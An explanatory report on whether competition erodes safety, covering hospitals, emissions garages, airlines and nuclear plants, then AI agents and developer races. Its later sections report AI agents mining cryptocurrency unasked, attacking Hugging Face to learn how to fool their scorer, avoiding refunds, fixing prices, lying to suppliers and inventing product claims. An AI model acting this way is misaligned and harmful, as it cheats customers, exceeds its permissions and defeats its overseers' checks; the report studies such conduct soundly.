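To see how the rules could have changed hospitals' behaviour, suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation costs a hospital £4,000, or £4,400 with an extra nurse who watches for complications. The hospital without the extra nurse can charge less. If the two compete for a buyer who sees the price but not the nursing, the buyer will choose the cheaper hospital and the more careful one will lose the business.

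Now suppose the government pays every hospital £5,000 for the operation, so no hospital can attract patients by charging less. The careful hospital earns £600 per patient instead of £1,000, so the nurse pays for herself if she attracts at least two-thirds more patients. The fixed price also has to cover the hospitals' costs. If the government paid only £3,900, hospitals would lose money on each operation and have no reason to attract patients.

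Patients also have to notice the difference, and some apparently did. Between 2003 and 2007, hospitals that started with low death rates gained more patients than those that started with high ones. In the 1990s, buyers could see little except prices and waiting times. Propper said that hospitals competed vigorously on waiting times at the time and neglected the kinds of quality that are harder to measure. She warned that letting prices vary again would bring back the problem (Medical Xpress, 2010).

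Publishing death rates in 1991 might not have been enough for buyers to identify the best hospitals. Only 29 per cent of the trusts in the best tenth in 1995/6 were still there a year later, because chance strongly affects the death rate of a hospital that treats about 300 heart attacks a year. A buyer who relied on one year's figures would often have picked the wrong hospital.

The government fixed prices and gave patients more choice and information at about the same time, so the English studies can't separate the effects of the two changes. American evidence suggests that fixed prices matter. Medicare pays hospitals fixed prices, and Gaynor and colleagues report that most studies of Medicare patients found better care where hospitals faced more competition. One study of Los Angeles found the opposite. The results are mixed where hospitals negotiate their prices.

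### Car inspections in New York

Fixed prices encourage firms to compete on whatever else their customers want. New York State requires most cars to pass an emissions test, and private garages do the testing for a fixed fee of about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers of polluting cars want them to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in which garage a driver chooses.

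A garage has good reason to please the drivers whose cars it tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and typically about half of that would be gross profit. Losing such a customer could cost a garage about $1,100 a year, far more than the fee for the test.

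The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. For each garage, the researchers counted the other garages within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). They compared pass rates after adjusting for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points on average. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so out of every 100,000 cars, 7,000 would normally fail. With one more rival, about 70 of those would pass, or one in every 100. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

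Garages might also pass more cars in busy areas for innocent reasons, such as learning better repair methods from one another. Bennett and colleagues made several comparisons to test this:

- Some garages belong to city governments, universities or utilities and inspect only their own vehicles. They can't lose customers, and their pass rates didn't rise when they had more neighbours.
- A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults, but several indicators then show that the car hasn't been driven enough for a full check. The rules allow two such indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, which makes the older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised the pass rate only for the older cars.
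- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to change garages, and competition made no clear difference to their results.
- New garages, which have few regular customers, responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did.

The four patterns are strong evidence that rivals encourage cheating, because better repairs can't easily explain all of them. But competition explains only part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of cars that should have failed. Most of those studies looked at an older test that was easier to manipulate, but even a fifth of that fraud would exceed what one additional rival seems to cause.

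Punishment was also uncommon. New York audited every garage at least once in 2010, then suspended or revoked the licences of 175, fewer than 2 per cent.

The same problem can arise wherever a firm chooses and pays its own inspector. Companies that issue bonds, for example, pay the agencies that rate the bonds' safety. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, which found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. Like the driver, a company that could hire any of ten private evaluators to certify its AI agent might look for the most lenient.

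### Airlines

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared the profit margins of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later accident records. She found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other dangerous incidents. The pattern was strongest among the smaller airlines.

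Rose's airline finding resembles Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that injuries rise when a firm is short of cash. Passengers can't see whether an airline has postponed maintenance, so a struggling airline may save money by postponing it without immediately losing bookings. But Rose measured profits rather than competition. A fuel shortage or a recession can also reduce profits, and bad management may cause both losses and accidents.

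Deregulation in the late 1970s exposed American airlines to much more competition. A study of industries after deregulation found that the long-term safety records of American aviation and railways improved, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. If lower profits were the main influence on safety, accidents should have become more common. The researchers warned, however, that rapid change, staff cuts and financial pressure could create dangers during the transition. Aircraft and safety rules also changed in these years, so the improvement doesn't prove that competition made flying safer, but it suggests that strict rules can prevent competition from making it more dangerous.

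### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear power offers a better comparison because only some American plants had to compete. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs, while an independent company sells power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

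Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. All four measures she examined fell at the sold reactors relative to the others: fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. However, the sold reactors were also producing much more electricity, which might have been expected to increase these problems.

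Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because shutdowns cost them more. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built. If a 1,000-megawatt plant earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, an independent owner loses $480,000 for each day it stands idle. A utility whose regulator lets it recover its costs from customers may lose much less. The independent owner therefore has more reason to replace a worn pump before it fails.

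Later research weakened the case that safety improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns of reactors and reports a much smaller effect after correcting problems with the data and methods. The effect was not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The evidence that competition made reactors more reliable also comes mainly from North America. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effects of similar reforms on reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

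So the sales probably didn't make American reactors less safe, at least in these respects, but they may not have made them safer either. The studies also can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Fires and malfunctions cost the owner money immediately, but the law limits the owner's liability for a catastrophe, so the owner may still spend too little on preventing one, as in Shavell's example of a nuclear power station.

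Hausman stresses that her explanation requires a safety regulator that can shut down a dangerous plant. Without one, an owner could earn more by running a plant that should be closed for repairs. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because the owner has few future profits to protect. Klein and Leffler's model has the same weakness when a seller is about to go out of business.

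### Does competition change people's morals?

Competition might make firms behave worse even if nobody in them becomes greedier. The economist Andrei Shleifer made this argument in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), using bribery as one of his examples. Suppose two importers each owe $10 in duty on every crate of shoes, and one pays a customs officer $2 per crate to ignore it. He can sell each crate for up to $8 less than his honest rival. She must then pay bribes too, accept lower profits, or leave the business. A sole importer could pay the duty and pass much of it on to her customers.

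The argument relies on the same kind of selection that Alchian described, in which the firms with the lowest costs survive whatever their owners intended. Shleifer thought competition also makes people richer over time, and that richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour and for governments that can enforce it, so he didn't conclude that societies should avoid competition.

Taking part in a market may also make people care less about harm. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They asked each participant in one group to choose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus to research, and the laboratories would otherwise have killed them. About 46 per cent of that group took the money and let the mouse die.

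In a second group, a seller and a buyer could share €20 if they agreed on a price, but the seller's mouse would then die. About 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, about 76 per cent were. Most of the difference therefore appeared with just one buyer and one seller, and adding rivals changed little.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir, challenged the experiment. Traders had decided repeatedly, while people choosing alone had decided only once. When the researchers let people choose alone several times, they too became more willing to cause harm. Repetition may explain what Falk and Szech had attributed to markets. This is still a reason to worry about businesses, where people make the same decision many times, but not a reason to think a monopoly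 would behave better.

Single experiments on this question can easily mislead, as Christoph Huber and colleagues showed in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, randomly selected 45 of the 95 designs they received, and assigned 18,123 people to them online.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in the competitive group would behave better than about 47 per cent of people in the other group, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

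The results varied a great deal between designs, and chance explained only part of the variation. The spread in true effects was about 1.6 times the average standard error, which measures how far an estimate may be off by chance. With about 400 people per design, the standard error is roughly 0.1, so the spread is about 0.16. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A team that happened to choose one of those could honestly report that competition is good for morals.

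These experiments are weak evidence about hospitals or power stations, because the stakes were small and the participants had no businesses to lose. But they give little support to the idea that competition generally makes people much less moral. The large differences between industries are more likely to come from what customers reward.

### What decides the direction?

Competition's effects on safety vary so much partly because markets differ in whether buyers can see how safe the product is, whether they suffer if it is unsafe, and whether sellers can win business by cutting the price.

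| Market | Can buyers see safety? | Do buyers bear the harm? | Can the price fall? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | No, their patients do | Yes | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | No | Fewer deaths |
| New York car inspections | They can see who passes their car | Mostly not | No | More cheating |
| US nuclear plants | Hardly | Mostly not | Yes | No clear decline in safety |

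The most important factor seems to be whether buyers bear the harm themselves, because that determines how they use information. Patients will avoid a hospital if they learn that it has a high death rate, whereas drivers will go to a garage if they learn that it passes every car. Publishing each garage's pass rate might therefore increase the cheating, unless the state used the figures to choose which garages to inspect.

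If buyers bear the harm but can't see the danger, letting sellers cut prices is risky. Each seller can spend less on safety and offer a discount, and buyers notice only the discount. Sellers may still take care if an accident would quickly cost them money, as a shutdown does at a nuclear plant, or if a regulator can stop them from selling. The nuclear plants had both safeguards, which may be why competition did no obvious damage even though electricity buyers couldn't judge their safety.

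The shopkeeper who can't tell whether a coding agent has protected her customers' card numbers is like the NHS buyers of the 1990s, because other people would bear much of the harm if it failed to. More competition between the companies that sell such agents would probably lower the price she pays, but it might also make her customers' data less secure.

Fixing the price of coding agents, as the government did for operations, would be a poor remedy. The shopkeeper would lose the benefit of cheaper software, and sellers might compete on speed or attractive web pages instead of security. Independent security tests would help more, as long as the sellers didn't choose the testers. The shopkeeper would also have more reason to read the results if she had to compensate her customers for a leak.

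These studies cover firms that compete for ordinary customers year after year, and the pressure to take risks could be stronger in a race between AI developers.

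## How have AI agents behaved when money was at stake?

AI agents may respond to the same incentives differently from people such as hospital managers and oil drillers. The direct evidence about agents is mostly from 2025 and 2026. Some of it comes from accidents in which agents took things nobody had told them to take, and the rest from experiments in which researchers told agents to make money or trained them to win customers.

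### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Mining a cryptocurrency means running calculations that help keep the currency's records, for a chance to earn new coins. It takes a lot of computing power, so criminals often do it on other people's machines. ROME, a language model that writes and runs code, apparently did something similar while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

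*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team discovered the mining. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The logs showed ROME starting the steps that led to the traffic. ROME's instructions did not mention mining, and its tasks did not require it. The mining took processors away from training and raised the team's costs.

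The team called such events "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. But an instrumental goal has to help with some other goal, and the team did not identify one. Omohundro's chess robot would seek money to buy computing power. ROME already had computing power and used it to mine coins, which would have helped with its coding tasks only if it could spend them. The team doesn't mention any plan to spend the coins, how much ROME mined or whose account received them.

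More mundane explanations are also possible. ROME had learned from an enormous amount of public code, some of which may mine cryptocurrency, so it might have reproduced a mining program while trying things out. It might also have installed software in which somebody had hidden a miner, and the logs would again show ROME starting the process. The incident is fairly good evidence that an agent can misuse valuable resources without being told to, but weak evidence that ROME wanted to be rich.

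### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers know much more about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

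Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

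The agents wanted a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find other runs of the test that might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing the answers. They did not specifically ask whether any agent wanted money, but the agents' largest projects were all about fooling the scorer.

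Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A selfish seeker of wealth would be unlikely to do that. Yet the incident fits the broader idea of instrumental convergence better than ROME's mining does. The agents sought information, passwords, access to computers and one another's help, all of which were useful for getting a passing score. Money was not much use to them because it couldn't buy one. What an agent gathers first seems to depend on what it lacks, which in this case was information.

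The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence of why they joined the attack, though it can leave out things that influenced them. Many acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined in anyway, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't fully explain why they didn't stop.

### A year of selling drinks and snacks

Agents pursue money when instructed to, and Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, shows what they will do to get it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying a daily fee. Some of the suppliers try to take advantage of it. According to TechFeed, the agent starts with $500, exchanges between 3,000 and 6,000 messages in a run, and is scored only on its final bank balance. It is instructed to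 do whatever it takes.

In the version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can e-mail one another, trade and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which model they were dealing with. An agent can win customers from its rivals by charging less, or persuade them all to charge more.

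In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished five runs on its own with an average of about $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Inc. It also cheated a customer by offering a $3.50 refund and then deciding not to pay it. In its review of the year, it credited "refund avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars, according to Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

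In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, a group of sellers that agree not to compete on price, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, the model also directed its rivals to expensive suppliers. When a machine run by one of OpenAI's models ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75 per cent. Raising the price of something scarce is ordinary business. The cartel was worse because customers could no longer avoid high prices by buying from another machine.

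Later models did not steadily improve or get worse. Opus 4.7 still deceived people to make money, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 competed against it and won while paying its customers' refunds. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models did. Andon Labs found no case of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also made less money than they had.

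Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, went back to the old tactics, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That plan is a small example of seeking power to make money. In the Arena against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, and it finished behind both.

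### The July 2026 round

GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the Arena in July. All three were paying $1.50 for each bottled drink. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes.

Such a betrayal is tempting because it can raise profits at first. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and makes $19.50 a day. If Sol charges $2.14, it sells all 90 at a profit of 64 cents and makes $57.60 a day until the others notice. They can then charge $2.13, and if the undercutting continues, the price falls towards their cost of $1.50.

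Sol's dishonesty towards its rivals was good for customers, though at first it saved them only a cent. Economists have long observed that cartels are fragile because their members cheat. But these agents could see one another's prices and send e-mails for free, so they could easily catch a cheat and negotiate again.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article links this conduct to a record average balance of $11,182 but wrongly places that result in the competitive test. TechFeed reports it as the average of five runs in which Opus 5 ran its business alone. In the competitive test, called the Arena, Sol won with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

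Opus 5 made about 37 per cent less with rivals than without them. This is consistent with competition pushing down its prices, but the comparison is weak because it sets one Arena round against an average of five solo runs.

### Did cheating pay?

The table sets each test's conduct beside its result.

| Test | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, alone and in the Arena | Avoided refunds, fixed prices and misled rivals | Made about $2,500 more than Gemini 3 Pro when each ran alone |
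| GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 paid refunds, while Opus 4.7 behaved much less ethically | GPT-5.5 won |
| Opus 4.8, alone and in the Arena | Fewer cartels and no deception found | Made less than earlier Claude models |
| Fable 5 against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices | Fable 5 came last |
| Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | Sol broke a price agreement, and Opus 5 invented quotes | Sol won, with Opus 5 close behind |

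GPT-5.5's win is the most encouraging of these results because it shows that an agent can pay refunds and still beat a less honest rival. Refunds are a fairly small cost. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding them, but it beat Gemini 3 Pro by about $2,500, so it would probably have kept most of its lead if it had paid them. Skill at buying stock and setting prices may affect profits more than petty fraud does.

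But GPT-5.5 might have made even more money by refusing refunds, and a contest between two different models can't show whether it would have. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was more honest, or because Anthropic changed something else that made it worse at business. A better experiment would take one model, forbid deception in half of its runs, and compare the profits.

A company choosing an agent by profit alone would get an honest one only when the most profitable agent happened to be honest. It would have picked GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.7, and its customers would have benefited. It would also have picked Opus 4.6 over Gemini 3 Pro and Sol over Kimi K3.

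The number of runs is also small. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 43 to 95 per cent. A single Arena round is even weaker evidence of how a model usually behaves.

### Orders, suspicions and real customers

Most human managers told to do whatever it takes would understand that their employer still expected them to obey the law, but an agent might take the instruction as permission to break it. The tests therefore show how agents behave under a reckless employer. This is useful to know because some employers are reckless, but an agent told to treat customers fairly might behave differently.

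Gay Pages SA reports that Opus 4.6 had also worked out that it was in a simulation, and the researchers at Andon Labs thought this partly explained its conduct. If no real customer existed, keeping the $3.50 refund hurt nobody, and lying to a rival was no worse than bluffing at cards. In a real shop, it might have paid the refund. But an agent that suspects a test could also behave unusually well to pass, so the results can be either too alarming or too reassuring.

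The simulated market also had no effective enforcement. In July the agents could report one another to the management, but it never acted, according to TechRepublic. As in Klein and Leffler's model, no reputation premium is large enough to keep a seller honest if nobody ever catches it cheating, so an agent that cares only about its bank balance will cheat. Andon Labs could test this by having the management fine proven cheats in only some rounds.

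Real vending machines have provided much less evidence. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a network of seven machines run by six language models. The machines had more than 500 human users and had taken in just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. Andon Labs monitored them for scams, deception and power-seeking, but sales that small offer few chances for a large fraud.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes almost the opposite problem in the first month of a small shop that an older Claude model ran in the company's office. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free gifts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The comparison shows that putting an agent in charge of a shop doesn't always make it willing to exploit people. It doesn't show that newer models are greedier, because this agent also had different instructions and regular conversations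 with its customers.

### Training a model to win customers

Vending-Bench tests models after their developers finish training them. Competition could also change a model during training, if its developer kept strengthening whatever persuaded the most customers. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories.

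The training worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages from the same source, such as an Amazon product description.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model with a different personality for each, comment on the messages and choose one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one that most of them chose. In a second version of the method, the model also learns to predict their comments.
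4. The researchers test the model on new products, candidates and news stories. The audience compares its messages with those of the untrained model, and a third model, GPT-4o, checks each message for false or harmful content.

The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. The next table gives some results for the version with comments. A model that gained nothing from training would win half its comparisons.

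| Task and model | Comparisons won | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one case, a product description did not say what a watch cover was made of. The untrained model left the material out too, but a trained one wrote that it was soft, flexible silicone. Training had reinforced whatever the audience liked, and the audience could not check the claim, so this could happen without any intent to deceive. Alchian described the same kind of selection among firms.

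El and Zou also asked people to choose between pairs of pitches from the Llama model. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so its persuasive power extended beyond the simulated audience.

The figures for dishonesty are less impressive than they first seem. According to the paper's summary, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 is the trained model's lead over an even split, in percentage points, so it doesn't measure how much more a shop would sell. The two figures also come from different versions of the training. One gained 6.3 points and increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent, and the other gained 5.9 points and increased it by 14 per cent.

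The 14 per cent rise is also tiny in absolute terms, from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 across 1,024 products, and could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is too large to dismiss as chance. On the same task, however, the Llama model became more truthful while winning more readers. So competition for an audience can teach a model to deceive, but it doesn't always, perhaps because audiences sometimes like a message for reasons unrelated to any falsehood in it.

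### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

The vending agents fixed prices by e-mail, but much simpler programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program received only the previous round's prices and its own profit, and had no built-in knowledge of economics.

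The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the last round's prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random. It then corrected the estimate for the price it had charged:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

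Here *α* is how quickly the program learns and *δ* is how much it values the future. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old estimate is $100. If the program makes $8 and its best estimate for the next round is $110, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 110), or about $101.90.

Each unit cost $1 to make. Ordinary competition between the two sellers would have led to a price of about $1.47, while a single company that owned both would have charged about $1.92 and made more profit. Calvano and colleagues calculated what share of that extra profit the programs earned on average. It was about 85 per cent in a typical setting. If two shops would make $100 a day each by competing and $150 each by acting as a monopoly, an 85 per cent share would mean an average of $142.50 each. The share fell to 64 per cent with three programs and 56 per cent with four, so extra rivals helped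 customers but didn't restore full competition.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and after several rounds of low prices both gradually returned to the high ones. The programs had apparently learned to punish undercutting, which makes a cartel stable. Sol's rivals in the Arena would have needed to punish undercutting in the same way to make its $2.14 price unprofitable.

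The programs learned very slowly, typically needing about 850,000 rounds, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. A company could do most of the training in a simulation, but its real rival might not behave like the simulated one. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that such high prices may also arise because the programs stop experimenting too soon, rather than from any clever strategy. Customers pay more either way, but if too little experimenting is the cause, making the programs experiment more could bring prices down.

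Some evidence from real markets comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), in which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in ways typical of it. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both adopted the software, but not if only one did. An early draft put the increase at 28 per cent and found that it began only about a year after adoption, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. The software could have raised margins for other reasons, such as better forecasts of demand, but better forecasts should also have helped a station that adopted it alone.

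Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like Calvano's. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the agents were warned against anything that would undermine profits, and lower when they were told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

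In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that language models selling in a simulated market colluded more when they could message one another. Some models colluded more readily than others, as in Vending-Bench.

In most countries it is illegal for competitors to agree to fix prices, but it is usually legal for each seller to keep its price high because it expects the others to do the same. Calvano's programs made no agreement that a court could find. Opus 4.6 and Sol made their proposals by e-mail, so a competition authority that could read their messages would have had little difficulty proving price-fixing. It would lose that evidence if agents learned to coordinate prices without messages.

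## How have AI developers weighed safety against their rivals?

If an AI developer spends three extra months testing a model, a rival may launch first. Each developer therefore has a reason to take less care than it would without rivals. Developers acknowledge this pressure in their own policies. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their models, and both asked for rules that would slow every developer down.

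### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*. The team chooses a level of care, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

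A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how able either of them is. If both take complete care, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so the race is worth 0.50 to each. But a team that cuts its care to 0.9 wins about 59.5 per cent of the time. If it wins, its AI works nine times in ten, so the race is now worth 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, to it. The other team has the same reason to cut its care, so the cuts continue.

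| Care both teams take | Value of the race to each | Value to a team that alone cuts its care by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The two teams stop cutting care at 0.5, because below that level each would lose more from the added risk of disaster than it would gain by winning more often. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and the race is worth half as much to each team as it was with complete care. Both teams would prefer to return to complete care, but a team that did so alone would usually lose the race.

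When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, each takes care equal to *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete care. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and *µ* is how much ability matters to winning. Teams therefore take less care as their number or enmity grows. They take more when *µ* is higher, because ability then decides the race and skimping on care gains a team little.

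Teams generally take less care when they know more about one another. If all the teams can see each other's ability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Suppose the leader's ability is 0.8, its rival's is 0.6, and the enmity is 1. The rival would rather take no care than lose, and taking none would give it a score of 0.6. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own care to 0.2. The next table gives the chance of disaster in several cases, using the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*.

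| Case | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own ability, *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

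The model has a single race with a single winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. It therefore leaves out market discipline, where a developer whose faulty agent injures only its own customers would lose them to more careful rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a huge disaster may not make AI developers slow down if the winner gains a large advantage. Suppose a company is sure that a rival will launch an AI with a 10 per cent chance of disaster unless the company launches an equally risky one first. The company faces that 10 per cent risk either way, so its choice depends on the prize for being first and not on the size of the disaster. The reasoning fails if the rival would also wait.

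### What could change the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies don't race their rivals at the expense of safety, since they also gain by launching early. They answered that regulators, courts and customers have penalized carelessness in older industries, which raises the lowest standard a company can get away with.

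In the two-team example, if a regulator required care of at least 0.9, both teams would choose exactly 0.9. The risk would fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and the race would be worth 0.45 to each team instead of 0.25, so even selfish teams would welcome the rule. If the winner instead faced a penalty of half the prize's value after a disaster, each team would choose care of about 0.83, and the risk would be 17 per cent. But a company that had just caused a disaster might be unable to pay, like Shavell's judgment-proof party.

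Askell and colleagues thought all these pressures were weaker for AI. They cited uninformed customers and harm to outsiders. They also pointed out that regulators and even developers struggle to measure how safe a system is, and that a company can move to another country to avoid a strict law. A developer with a sudden, enormous lead might not need to worry about customers or courts at all.

They also doubted that being first is always so valuable. A later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. And if the race never ends, companies can respond to how their rivals behaved earlier, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-time race.

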